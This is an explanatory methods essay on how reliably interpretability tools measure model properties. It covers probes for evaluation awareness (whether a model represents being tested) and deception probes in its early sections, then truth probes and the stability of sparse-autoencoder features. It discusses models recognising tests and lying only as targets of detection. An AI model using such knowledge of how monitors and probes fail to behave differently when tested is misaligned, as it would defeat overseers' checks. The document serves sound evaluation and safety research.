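Studies have reached conflicting conclusions about whether evaluation awareness grows with model size. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, measured it in 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters and concluded that it does. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, measured it in 11 models and found no such trend. In the Gemma 2 family, the AUROC fell from 0.756 for the smallest model to 0.586 for the largest, and in the Qwen2.5 family it rose and fell. Both studies treated the score as a property of the model.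 Noël tested how much the score depends on the wording of the contrast prompts.

### One contrast in 36 wordings

Noël wrote six framings that announce an evaluation and six that describe ordinary use. For example, one evaluation framing places the model in a trial monitored by an oversight team, and one ordinary framing places it in a private chat. Pairing each evaluation framing with each ordinary one gives 36 wordings of the contrast. Noël put the same task texts in every framing, so only the framings could make the directions differ.

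Noël scored each direction on 400 other prompts, half tests and half ordinary requests. The score is the distance between the AUROC and 0.5 at the layer where that distance is largest, so AUROCs of 0.7 and 0.3 both score 0.2.

The table shows the scores of four Qwen2.5 models. The evaluation framing is always the monitored trial, and only the ordinary framing changes. The last column is the correlation between the score and the logarithm of the number of parameters.

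| Ordinary framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Service behind an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher would report that evaluation awareness rises with model size if they happened to choose the first framing, and that it falls if they chose the third. The fall comes almost entirely from the smallest model, since the other three have nearly the same score. Across all 36 wordings, 21 correlations with model size were positive and 15 were negative.

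A correlation based on four models could easily be noise, so Noël split the 400 scoring prompts into halves and calculated each wording's trend on both. The two halves' trends correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after a standard correction for the smaller number of prompts. The trends are therefore mostly repeatable for these four models, but they might differ for four other models of the same sizes.

Noël repeated the experiment on six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models. The correlations again had both signs, but 67% were positive for Qwen3 and 83% for OLMo-2. A researcher who picked one wording at random would get the less common sign about one time in three for Qwen3 and one in six for OLMo-2.

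### How much the direction changes

The directions themselves also depend on the wording. Across ten models, the average cosine similarity was 0.9995 between two directions built from the same wording but different task texts, and 0.37 (an angle of about 68 degrees) between two directions built from different wordings.

The first number is so high partly because Noël used the same task text on both sides of the contrast, so most of its effect cancels in the subtraction. A direction built from a single task text had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the direction from the full set. In the contrast set that Manek used, the questions vary, and a direction from a single question had a cosine similarity of only 0.14. Noël's comparison shows that the framing matters much more than the task text in this design, but it doesn't show that researchers can always ignore the choice of examples.

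Noël also divided the variance of the directions into parts. All wordings shared 27% of it, 40% was specific to the evaluation framing, and 32% was specific to the ordinary framing. These shares imply a cosine similarity of about 0.27 for two wordings with no framing in common, 0.59 for two with the same ordinary framing, and 0.67 for two with the same evaluation framing. Each wording has 25, 5 and 5 partners of these kinds, which gives the observed average:

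(25 × 0.27 + 5 × 0.59 + 5 × 0.67) / 35 ≈ 0.37

The 0.37 therefore slightly overstates the agreement between researchers who write both framings independently. But 0.27 is far above what random directions would give in a space of this size, so the wordings have something in common. Averaging directions over many wordings would keep the common part and shrink the rest. By the same arithmetic, the averages from two independent 6 × 6 sets should have a cosine similarity of about 0.70. The common part may represent testing or some other difference between the two sets of framings, such as the mention of observers.

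### Generalizability theory

Psychologists and educational researchers use generalizability theory to estimate how much choices like these each contribute to the variation in scores. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out the theory in a 1972 book. The things a researcher wants to compare, such as students or language models, are the objects of measurement, and each kind of choice, such as the wording, is a facet.

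A facet such as wording can shift all models' scores equally or affect some models more than others. Suppose model A scores 0.60 with one wording and 0.70 with another, while model B scores 0.70 and 0.80. The second wording raises both scores by 0.10, and B is ahead with either wording. Now suppose A scores 0.60 and 0.80, while B scores 0.70 with both wordings. B is ahead with the first wording and A with the second, and their averages are equal. This interaction between model and wording makes a ranking based on a single wording unreliable.

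*Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) gives an example in which students write essays on several topics and several raters grade every essay. The variance between students is 0.25. Students also differ in which topics they do better on, and this interaction between students and topics has a variance of 0.15. The interaction between students and raters has a variance of 0.04, and the remaining variance is 0.12.

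Averaging reduces each source of error in proportion to the number of conditions averaged. With three topics and two raters, the error variance is

0.15/3 + 0.04/2 + 0.12/6 = 0.09

The generalizability coefficient is the variance between students divided by the sum of that variance and the error:

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.09) = 0.74

One topic and six raters would also require six grades per student, but the error would be 0.15 + 0.04/6 + 0.12/6, or about 0.18. The coefficient would fall to 0.59. Extra raters cannot make up for a lack of topics, because every rater grades the same essay.

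This coefficient excludes differences that affect all students equally, such as the difficulty of a topic, because they don't change the ranking. They matter if students must reach a fixed pass mark, so Brennan's index of dependability counts them as error. The index is 0.68 in this example.

### Wordings and items in the formula

In Noël's study, models take the place of students, wordings the place of topics, and items (the prompts that the direction is scored on) the place of raters. Noël divided the items into four blocks. For k wordings and n blocks, the coefficient is

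coefficient = M / (M + MW/k + MI/n + R/(kn))

M is the variance between models, MW is the variance of the interaction between models and wordings, MI is the variance of the interaction between models and items, and R is the remaining variance. Only the ratios matter, so M can be set to 1. Noël's published results then imply that MW is about 45.6, MI about 3.4 and R about 32.

The usual study has one wording. With all four blocks of items, its coefficient is

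1 / (1 + 45.6 + 3.4/4 + 32/4) = 1/55.5 = 0.018

If the number of items grows without limit, MI/n and R/(kn) vanish, but the interaction with the wording remains:

1 / (1 + 45.6) = 0.021

If the number of wordings grows without limit instead, only the interaction with the items remains:

1 / (1 + 3.4/4) = 0.541

These limits hold the other facet at different levels. Noël describes that level only as "the design's value", but the published numbers are consistent only if the limit of 0.021 uses one wording and the limit of 0.541 uses four blocks of items. With one block, the second limit would be about 0.23. The coefficient can exceed 0.541 and approaches 1 if both wordings and items increase.

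Differences between models account for only 0.8% of the total variance in single scores, partly because the total also includes differences that affect all models equally. The rankings of the four models also agree little across the 36 wordings. Kendall's W, a simpler statistic, was 0.066, where 1 means the models rank in the same order under every wording and a value close to 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

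The directions can separate tests from ordinary prompts even when the coefficient is low. *Beyond classical metrics* (Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026) describes a "reliability paradox" in psychology, where a task can produce a strong effect in nearly everyone but still be poor at distinguishing between people. Likewise, if four models recognise tests about equally well, even a good measure will rank them unreliably. Noël's results on other models are consistent with this possibility, as the model's share of the variance was 3.2% for Qwen3 and 13.1% for OLMo-2. In all three families, however, the interaction between model and wording was larger than the interaction between model and item, so adding wordings would improve reliability more than adding items.

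### How many wordings a comparison needs

A common target for the coefficient is 0.80. Given the variances Noël measured for Qwen2.5, no number of wordings is enough to reach this target with the four blocks of items. With seven times as many items, the formula still requires about 360 wordings.

Noël's estimate of about nine wordings depends on a more generous assumption, that models differ as much as their published scores suggest. The published scores of the four models span 0.102, but their averages over the 36 wordings span only 0.023. A range 4.4 times as wide corresponds to a variance about 20 times as large. If M is 20 and there are enough items to ignore the error they cause, nine wordings give

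20 / (20 + 45.6/9) = 0.80

With four blocks of items, the number would be about 13. The assumption is also doubtful because the published range comes from a single wording, so it includes the interaction that the extra wordings are supposed to average out. The variances measured in OLMo-2 provide some independent support, since they give an estimate of ten wordings.

The formula also treats the 36 wordings as independent draws, although Noël made them all from twelve framings, so one unusual evaluation framing affects six wordings. The coefficient for the full design is 0.629 if the analysis ignores these shared framings and 0.257 if it accounts for them. Accounting for them also raises the number needed from nine wordings to 56 evaluation framings. All of these figures for Qwen2.5 depend on a variance estimated from four models, so nine is best read as evidence that one wording is far too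 few.

### Which wordings belong in the set

The size of the interaction depends on which wordings the researcher includes. Almost any score would look reliable across six near-copies of one sentence and unreliable across six sentences about different things. Brennan leaves this choice to the researcher, who has to state it so that others can judge whether it suits their purposes.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) covers language models that grade essays and similar texts. It treats a paraphrase that changes the quality being graded, for instance by adding a criterion, as a different instrument rather than another wording. Kishore recommends changing only irrelevant features, such as the order of instructions, and asking two experts to confirm that the versions are equivalent before collecting data. Six to ten versions give a much steadier estimate than three or four.

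By this rule, some of Noël's framings may not belong together. The evaluation framings include a monitored trial, a certification, a leaderboard and an exercise in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. A model could recognise one of these more easily than another, and part of the interaction would reflect real differences between models. For an evaluator who wants a general measure of evaluation awareness, all of these framings are reasonable examples and the variation between them counts as error. An evaluator interested only in safety audits should write several versions of an audit and leave out the leaderboard. The published studies make general claims, so Noël's broad set is a fair test of them. However, one researcher designed the set, and it is not a sample of the framings researchers write.

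Research on deception has the same problem. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes to detect deception in Gemma 2 9B. Each probe compared activations under an instruction to be honest with those under an instruction to be dishonest. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' AUROC, while the layer explained 2.7%, the training facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the choice of instructions explained 71.0%.

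Natarajan and colleagues see these differences as evidence that there are several kinds of deception. On one dataset of lies told under pressure, the standard instructions gave an AUROC of 0.374, while instructions about dishonesty under pressure gave 0.697. The instructions deliberately covered 16 kinds of deception, and seven pairs were controls without any deception, so a large share of variance is partly a result of the design. When the researchers picked the best instructions for each dataset after seeing the results, the average AUROC was 0.797, compared with 0.689 for the standard ones. The best single pair, chosen on separate examples, reached only 0.721. An average of 0.797 is therefore realistic only for someone who knows in advance which kind of deception to expect.

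Averaging over wordings cannot remove an error that all of them share. Kishore shows this with simulated grades in which every grader favours longer answers. With four prompts and three models, the coefficient was 0.93 and the average grades agreed well with human ones. But for each standard deviation of length, the grades rose 0.23 points more than human grades did. This bias raised the coefficient because it created consistent differences between the answers. Contrast prompts that all use formal language for tests would have a similar effect.

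### Choices that papers leave out

Choices other than wording also affect the score. Noël wrote 12 versions of the analysis that all fit the published description. They differed in which layers were eligible for the best score, whether the average over tokens included blank tokens, whether long prompts were cut, and how lines ended. When Noël added the version as another facet, it accounted for 27.5% of the total variance, more than any other component in that analysis.

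Whether this variation counts as error depends on the claim. Rocha and colleagues explain that a facet is fixed if the researcher wants to draw conclusions only about the conditions used, and random if the researcher wants to generalize to others. Noël's coefficient was 0.526 with the version of the analysis fixed, but only 0.041 when the conclusions had to extend to other versions. Two groups that use the same code can therefore compare models much more reliably than two groups that each write their own code from a paper.

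Noël also measured the floor for this score by building directions with no relevant content from Manek's contrast set, which consists of about 200 questions, each with two opposite answers. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the activations for the two answers to question i. The usual direction is the average of aᵢ − bᵢ. Noël multiplied each difference by a random sign before averaging:

random direction = average of sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), where each sᵢ is +1 or −1

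This keeps the prompts, layers and method but removes the consistent difference between the answers. Across four Qwen2.5 models and two prompt formats, the random directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores.

A meaningless direction can score this well for two reasons. The score comes from the best layer, so a lucky result at any layer can raise it. The tests and ordinary requests being scored also differ in many superficial ways, and word counts alone separate them with an AUROC of 0.993. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites evidence that paired designs, which vary format and testing separately, can recover a real signal.

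Noël checked which published scores were at least two standard deviations above this floor. One model passed when the instruction was in the system prompt, two others passed when it was in the user's message, and none passed with both formats. For example, the smallest model's published score was 0.211, and its floor was 0.148 with one format and 0.206 with the other. Manek's released code contains both formats and does not record which one produced the published scores. These results show only that this score cannot reliably distinguish the directions from ones that carry no information about testing; the directions may still carry some.

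### What happens to the two published trends

Noël could apply only one correction to Chaudhary and colleagues' result, which was to subtract the score that choosing the best layer would produce by chance. The result held, with the correlation between score and model size falling only from 0.600 to 0.561. Nobody has applied the random-sign test, which would require running models of up to 70 billion parameters, or repeated the study with other wordings.

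Manek also reported that the best layer for reading evaluation awareness moves from late to early as models grow. Noël found that the scores are nearly equal across many layers, so a different sample of prompts typically moved the best layer across 26% of the model's depth, and in one case across 83%. The shift may be real, but the best layer varies too much with the choice of prompts to establish it.

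Noël attributes the opposite trends in the two studies to wording, since both fall within the range that the 36 wordings produced. But both studies, by Chaudhary and colleagues and by Manek, appear to have used the same 203 contrast pairs, from *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, so wording alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement. They also measured different models, which could be enough to explain it. Noël's experiment does show that either study might have found the opposite trend with another wording, but it does not show whether the models represent being tested.

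### When two labels are not enough

Like the contrast prompts, the labels can determine a result. Most truth probes learn from statements that a researcher has labelled true or false, so they cannot represent a statement the model has no information about. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) add a third label, "neither", in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. They define a statement as true for a model if what the model has learned supports the statement strongly enough, false if it supports the negation strongly enough, and neither otherwise.

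They tested this on 16 models, with statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. The statements labelled "neither" used invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They compared binary probes, trained only on true and false statements, with multiclass probes trained on all three kinds. To give the binary probes a way to abstain, they added a calibration step and counted a statement as "neither" unless exactly one of the two labels was plausible.

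The binary probes still often confidently classified invented statements as true or false. The multiclass probes did much better, but the comparison favours them because the binary probes were trained without "neither" statements. A multiclass probe might also detect the unfamiliar names themselves. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that their invented statements need checking against more natural cases of missing knowledge.

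The choice of labels also affects what a researcher can discover about the geometry of truth. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that the direction for "true" and the direction for "false" are not exact opposites, and concluded that models do not store truth and falsehood on a single axis. A binary probe could never show this because it has only one direction, whose reverse stands for "false". But training on three labels can produce the result even in a simple case where truth and falsehood do lie on one axis. Suppose the average activations are (1, 0) for true statements, (−1, 0) for false ones and (0, 1) for the rest. Subtracting the average of the other two groups from each gives

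- direction for "true": (1, 0) − (−0.5, 0.5) = (1.5, −0.5)
- direction for "false": (−1, 0) − (0.5, 0.5) = (−1.5, −0.5)

The two directions have a cosine similarity of −0.8, where exact opposites would have −1. True and false statements differ only on the first axis here, but both directions tilt because they must also exclude the "neither" statements. The angle between them therefore depends on the three labels as well as the model. Comparing the positions of the three groups directly would be a better test of the single-axis claim.

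### Running a test under two labelling rules

Researchers can disagree about how to label statements even when they use only two labels. Bissau is not in Congo, but Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that a model may never have learned anything about Bissau. A researcher could label statements by the facts, by what the model appears to know, or by what people commonly believe. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) notes that a probe for truth may track common belief instead.

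Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, show how to measure the effect of such a choice. They first trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else, including statements about fictional places such as Bikini Bottom. They then relabelled some of the fictional or invented statements as true, retrained the probe at the same layer with the same settings, and scored both probes on the same factually true statements. Their measure is the share of statements that the first probe had called true and the second did not:

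retraction rate = statements no longer called true / statements first called true

Across 21 models, the median rates stayed below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for words. The labels of the borderline cases therefore had little effect on how the probes classified clear ones. The measure excludes the borderline statements, where the two probes are most likely to disagree.

Dies and colleagues also examined the true statements that changed. Many were ambiguous or only loosely true, such as the claim that a violin is a string. Others involved a place name with several meanings, such as Lima in Ohio, or a rare technical term. A language model suggested these themes and the analysis was exploratory, but the list is useful for finding statements whose labels a researcher should reconsider.

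An evaluator can apply the same method to evaluation awareness. One defensible rule is to label a prompt as a test if it came from an evaluator. Another is to label it as a test if a careful reader would take it for one. The two rules give most prompts the same label, but they give different labels to an audit that looks like ordinary work and to an exam question that a real user has pasted into a chat.

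Suppose the two labeling rules agree on 900 of 1,000 new prompts and disagree on 60 audits and 40 pasted exam questions. The evaluator trains one probe on each rule's labels, with the same activations and settings, and scores both on all 1,000 prompts. A probe could get every disputed prompt wrong and still be 90% accurate overall, so the evaluator should report accuracy separately for the agreed and disputed prompts, and read the disputed ones.

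A third probe, trained only on prompts where the rules agree, makes the disputed cases more informative because its training favours neither rule. If it scores the pasted exam questions as tests and the audits as ordinary use, it has probably learned what tests look like and would miss a realistic audit. If it does the reverse, it may have found a subtler sign of where the prompts came from. The evaluator should look for that sign in the text before concluding that the model recognises it.

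Each probe may also match its own rule's labels on the disputed prompts. The activations then contain information about both distinctions, and the evaluator's labels determine which one the probe detects.

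## Retraining the decoder with new seeds and widths

An SAE learns its features without labels, which avoids disputes over labelling, but its training starts from random numbers. Suppose an evaluator finds that feature 2,117 of an SAE is active on test prompts but almost never on ordinary ones. If the evaluator retrains the SAE on the same activations with a new seed, the new dictionary may contain no such feature. A wider dictionary may contain three narrower features instead. The evaluator then has to work out whether feature 2,117 describes the model or only one training run of the SAE.

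### The decoder's seed and the model's seed

A researcher can change the decoder's seed by training a new SAE from new starting values on the same language model activations. Checking whether the feature reappears tests whether the activations and the training method are enough to determine it. Changing the model's seed means retraining the language model and fitting a decoder to the new copy, which tests whether a finding holds for other models trained by the same recipe.

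If a feature disappears when the decoder is retrained with a new seed, that is a reason to doubt the reading. A feature that survives new decoder seeds may still be a real property of the model, even if it is missing when the model itself is retrained. An evaluator who assesses one model before release therefore needs to vary only the decoder's seed. Someone who claims that all models of a certain design represent the fact that they are being tested needs to vary the model's seed as well. This takes far more compute, and few studies do it.

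In much of the research on SAEs, a new seed changes only the starting values. Paulo and Belrose trained their SAEs on the same data in the same order. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, and they warn that a shared order probably makes features easier to match. Published match rates may therefore be higher than a researcher would get by also shuffling the data.

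Reusing a seed can also create agreement. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed. Features in SAEs for neighbouring layers may therefore be similar partly because the SAEs had identical starting values.

### Matching features and choosing a threshold

The features of an SAE have no fixed order, so feature 12 in one run may correspond to feature 9,000 in another. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compare each feature's direction with every direction in the other run's dictionary and keep the highest cosine similarity. They count the feature as matched if that similarity is at least 0.7, which is an angle of about 46 degrees or less.

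Under this rule, two features can have the same partner. Paulo and Belrose prevent this with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. The choice makes little difference in practice. When Gerasimov and colleagues tried both rules, the two sets of matched features overlapped by 98%.

The choice of vectors to compare matters more. Each SAE feature has a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction, and an encoder direction, which helps determine when it is active. Paulo and Belrose count a feature as shared only if both directions match it to the same partner, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) report that for ordinary SAEs on the small model Pythia-70M, just under 10% of features had a match by decoder direction, but fewer than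 2% passed the stricter test.

A threshold also needs a comparison with chance. For N random directions in d dimensions, the best match for a given direction has a cosine of roughly

√(2 ln N / d)

For a random direction compared with 16,384 others in 768 dimensions, the largest cosine is about √(19.4/768), or 0.16. This formula slightly overestimates the typical value, which is closer to 0.14. A cosine of 0.7 between unrelated random directions is therefore practically impossible.

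The directions in a real dictionary are less evenly spread than random ones, so Lim and colleagues used a more demanding control. They randomly rotated one whole dictionary, which preserves the angles between its directions but destroys any correspondence with the other dictionary. No feature reached 0.7 after the rotation.

Two features matched at above-chance similarity may still be different, because when two directions have a cosine of 0.7, the projection of one onto the other has only about half of its squared length. The researcher should also check that both features are active on the same inputs. Lim and colleagues found that the activations of matched features had a median correlation of 0.90, while those of the second-best matches had a median correlation of at most 0.03.

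Researchers can also compare the descriptions of matched features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) asked a language model to rate how similar two features' descriptions were, from 1 to 10, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. The average rating was 8.3 for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 and 4.1 for pairs between 0.34 and 0.58.

Gerasimov and colleagues provide another baseline by training SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, where few features were stable across a wide range of thresholds. Descriptions of these features could still score well, as Heap and colleagues had also found, so the stability test revealed a failure that the description scores did not.

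### How many runs a stable feature needs

With more than two runs, the researcher can calculate a reappearance rate for each feature. Gerasimov and colleagues choose one SAE as the anchor and compare it with N others:

reappearance rate = number of other SAEs with a match / N

Finding a feature in every one of a few runs is weak evidence that it returns reliably. If the runs are independent and the feature returns in each with probability p, it returns in all N with probability pᴺ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% lower bound on p, which for five runs is 0.05^(1/5), or about 0.55.

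| Runs, all with a match | 95% lower bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.86 |
| 59 | 0.95 |
| 95 | 0.97 |

A researcher therefore needs to see a feature return in 59 out of 59 runs to conclude that it returns at least 95% of the time. Likewise, a feature that never returns in five runs could still have a true return rate of 0.45.

Having many features makes this worse. If 4,000 features in a dictionary each have a true return rate of 0.5, about 125 of them will return in all five runs by luck. An evaluator who looks for a test feature that returned in every run might pick one of these.

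Two or three runs can still give a useful estimate of the share of a dictionary's features that reappear, because that figure averages over thousands of features. They cannot establish which individual features are reliable. Adding seeds also does not test changes that the researcher did not make, so 59 matches with the same training data are no evidence about what would happen with different data.

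### How much of a dictionary comes back

The 30% figure from Paulo and Belrose comes from SAEs with 131,072 features, trained on the output of an MLP in Llama 3 8B. For SAEs with 32,768 features trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M, 42% of the features passed the same test. The share rose with longer training but fell when the dictionary had more features or more of them could be active at once.

They then trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M. About 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the feature paired with it in another run had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to fragments inside words. A single SAE can therefore miss features that a person would find meaningful.

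Song and colleagues avoided a threshold by averaging the absolute cosine over all matched pairs, much as Nelson and colleagues did for their dictionary score. They obtained about 0.80 for an SAE with 16,384 features on Pythia-160M. They chose the settings that gave the highest consistency, so 0.80 is better read as what careful tuning can achieve than as a typical value.

Common features were much more stable than rare ones. In the same model, features active fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for the most active group. A feature used for safety audits would probably be rare in ordinary web text, so an evaluator should expect it to be less stable than average.

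Very small dictionaries can be much more consistent. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes a 15-feature SAE for sorting the sentences in a model's reasoning and reports that 93.3% of features matched across five seeds.

Runs can agree poorly with each other even when each has recovered the true features. Song and colleagues generated data from 80 known features and trained SAEs with 160 latents. The true features had an average cosine of 0.95 with their best matches in a dictionary, but the average between dictionaries was only 0.77 because each run filled its spare latents differently.

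In most settings, though, agreement and accuracy go together. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, compared seven methods on 16 kinds of synthetic data. Agreement across seeds correlated with recovery of the truth at 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for codes. But the synthetic data were sparse sums of fixed directions, which may not be true of a language model's activations.

### Unstable features in a stable space

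To find out what the unreliable features are, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. Features in the anchor SAE reappeared in the other 95 at an average rate of about 0.75. They called a feature stable if its rate was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. By these thresholds, 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

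The type of SAE had a large effect. A ReLU SAE penalizes the total strength of its features, a TopK SAE keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature. Explained variance is the R² of the SAE's reconstruction.

| SAE | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
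| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |

The most stable SAE in the table also has the worst reconstruction. A researcher who chooses an SAE by reconstruction error alone could therefore get a less repeatable dictionary. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting both stability and reconstruction error.

Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK ones, but Song and colleagues found the reverse, which they attribute to the many rarely active features in their ReLU SAEs. The ranking may depend on the settings, so researchers should measure the stability of the SAE they use.

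Unstable features had little effect on GPT-2's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted groups of features from the SAE's reconstruction, put the result back into the model, and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. Deleting unstable features did much less damage than deleting stable ones, even when they deleted four times as many unstable features to make up for those features' lower activity. This damage is averaged over ordinary text, so a feature that is active on only a few prompts could matter a great deal on those prompts and hardly change the average.

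The unstable features also responded to more superficial patterns. A typical one was active on words starting with "Tor", while a typical stable one was active on "so as to" and similar phrases. Given only a feature's description, GPT-5 correctly identified its group 88% of the time.

Unstable features could be noise, or different runs could be describing the same part of activation space with different directions. A three-dimensional example shows how the second case can arise. One SAE uses the axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The direction (1, 1, 1)/√3 has a cosine of only 0.58 with each of them, so it matches none at a threshold of 0.7. A second SAE can even have a complete set of directions without a single match:

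(2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3

The new axes are at right angles to each other, and none has a cosine above 0.67 with an original axis. The reappearance rate is therefore zero, even though the two sets span the same space and can rebuild exactly the same activations.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on synthetic data with 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had independent directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the first group in nearly every run, but features from the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25. The plane itself was much more consistent across runs than the directions within it.

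The pattern was similar in GPT-2, where the main dimensions spanned by one SAE's unstable features captured other SAEs' unstable features nearly as well as those SAEs' own main dimensions did. The synthetic experiment proves that a shared space can produce unstable features, but not that it causes every unstable feature in a real model.

The size of the space affects how impressive such agreement is. For two spaces of r dimensions, each with directions of length 1 at right angles, one measure is

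overlap = (sum of the squared cosines between all pairs of directions) / r

The overlap between two r-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space is 1 if they are identical and averages r/d if they are random. In 768 dimensions, random three-dimensional subspaces have an average overlap of 0.004. The unstable features in GPT-2 have an effective dimension of about 450 to 500, and random 480-dimensional subspaces have an average overlap of 0.63. Reports of a repeatable subspace should therefore include its dimension and the overlap expected by chance.

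If feature 2,117 does not return after retraining but a small space containing it does, the evaluator can still claim that the model's activations separate tests from ordinary prompts within that space, but not that one direction in it represents "test".

### Predicting stability from a single run

Training dozens of SAEs is expensive, so Lim and colleagues asked whether a single run already contains enough information to predict which features will return. They trained three SAEs of 8,192 features on Pythia-70M and called a feature stable if it had a match in both other runs. With 64 active features per token, 64% were stable. (With 256 active features per token, only 3.4% were.)

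They then fitted a classifier to six statistics from one SAE, such as how often a feature is active and how much it contributes to reconstruction. It separated stable features from unstable ones with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for activation frequency alone. The best single statistic, at 0.82, was neighbour crowding, a feature's average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary.

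Features in crowded regions returned more often. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought a crowded region would leave more freedom to choose between directions. One possible reason for the result is that crowded regions contain concepts important enough for every run to represent them in detail.

Crowding could also produce false matches, since a feature in a crowded region has more nearby directions to match. However, matched features were active on the same tokens, and this agreement was highest in the most crowded regions, which is evidence against false matches. This result is consistent with the shared-space explanation of unstable features, because the check covered only features that had a match.

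The classifier worked almost as well on larger Pythia models as classifiers trained on those models did. On GPT-2, its AUROC fell to 0.41, but rose to 0.77 after the researchers rescaled the six statistics to suit that model. The method can help an evaluator decide which features to investigate first, but it cannot replace retraining for a feature that a safety claim depends on, particularly as the "stable" label here is based on only two other runs.

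### Training methods that give more consistent features

Other researchers have tried to make the dictionaries themselves more repeatable. A standard SAE uses one fixed encoder to estimate every code, and its mistakes affect how the dictionary learns. Choi and colleagues replace the encoder with an optimisation for each input. Their method has three steps:

- It finds the sparse code that best rebuilds the activation from the current dictionary.
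- It keeps the selected features and recalculates their strengths without the sparsity penalty, which would make them too small.
- It updates the dictionary, with an added penalty when two features active on the same input have very similar directions.

They tested it on two image models and two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. The average cosine between matched directions from different seeds was 0.84, and the average correlation between matched codes was 0.78. These are 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the average for six kinds of SAE, but only 1.9% and 13.3% higher than the best SAE on each measure, so the main advantage is in the codes.

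The result contrasts with Nelson and colleagues' finding that searching for each code separately reduced agreement on Pythia-160M. They searched only after training, with dictionaries that had learned alongside an ordinary encoder. Choi and colleagues search throughout training, so the dictionary can adapt to the better codes. This slows training, and nobody knows yet whether the gains hold for models with billions of parameters.

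One of their checks also exposes a weakness in consistency scores, which can rise when a dictionary learns nearly the same feature many times. Without the penalty on similar features, the average cosine on Pythia-160M rose slightly, from 0.81 to 0.84, but the dictionary of 12,288 features contained 3,191 near-duplicates.

Consistency can also rise because most features disappear. Jedryszek and Crook added a small penalty on the SAE's weights, and the share of features that passed the strict matching test rose from under 2% to about 35%. That share counts only features that survived training. In one pair of SAEs, all 16,384 features survived without the penalty and 1,699 survived with it. At the reported shares, fewer than about 330 features were shared without the penalty and roughly 600 with it. The number of shared features rose, but by much less than their share did. Jedryszek and Crook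 suspect that much of the benefit comes from choosing a smaller dictionary.

Gerasimov and colleagues avoided this loss by pooling features from several SAEs, removing near-duplicates, and initializing a new SAE of the original size with the features that recurred most often. After brief further training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had fewer unstable features. The method requires training several SAEs first, so it saves little effort over using those runs to test stability directly.

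### Width and feature splitting

A new width changes the level of detail as well as the random start. Suppose a model represents "pet", "dog" and "cat" with three directions, p, d and c, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other. A text about a dog has the activation p + d, and a text about a cat has p + c. What the SAE learns depends on how many features it can spend on pets:

- With one feature, it learns roughly 2p + d + c, which is active on both texts.
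- With two, it learns p + d and p + c. Each text needs only one active feature, and no feature is active on all pets.
- With three, it can learn p, d and c separately, but each text then needs two active features.

The change from one feature to two is called feature splitting. A researcher looking for the general "pet" feature in the medium dictionary would not find it, although every activation still contains p. If the SAE can use only one feature per text, adding a third feature to the dictionary does not bring the general feature back.

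Comparing directions can also miss splitting. The general feature in the smallest dictionary has a cosine of 0.87 with the dog feature in the medium one. A threshold of 0.7 would count this as a match, even though the dog feature does not respond to cats.

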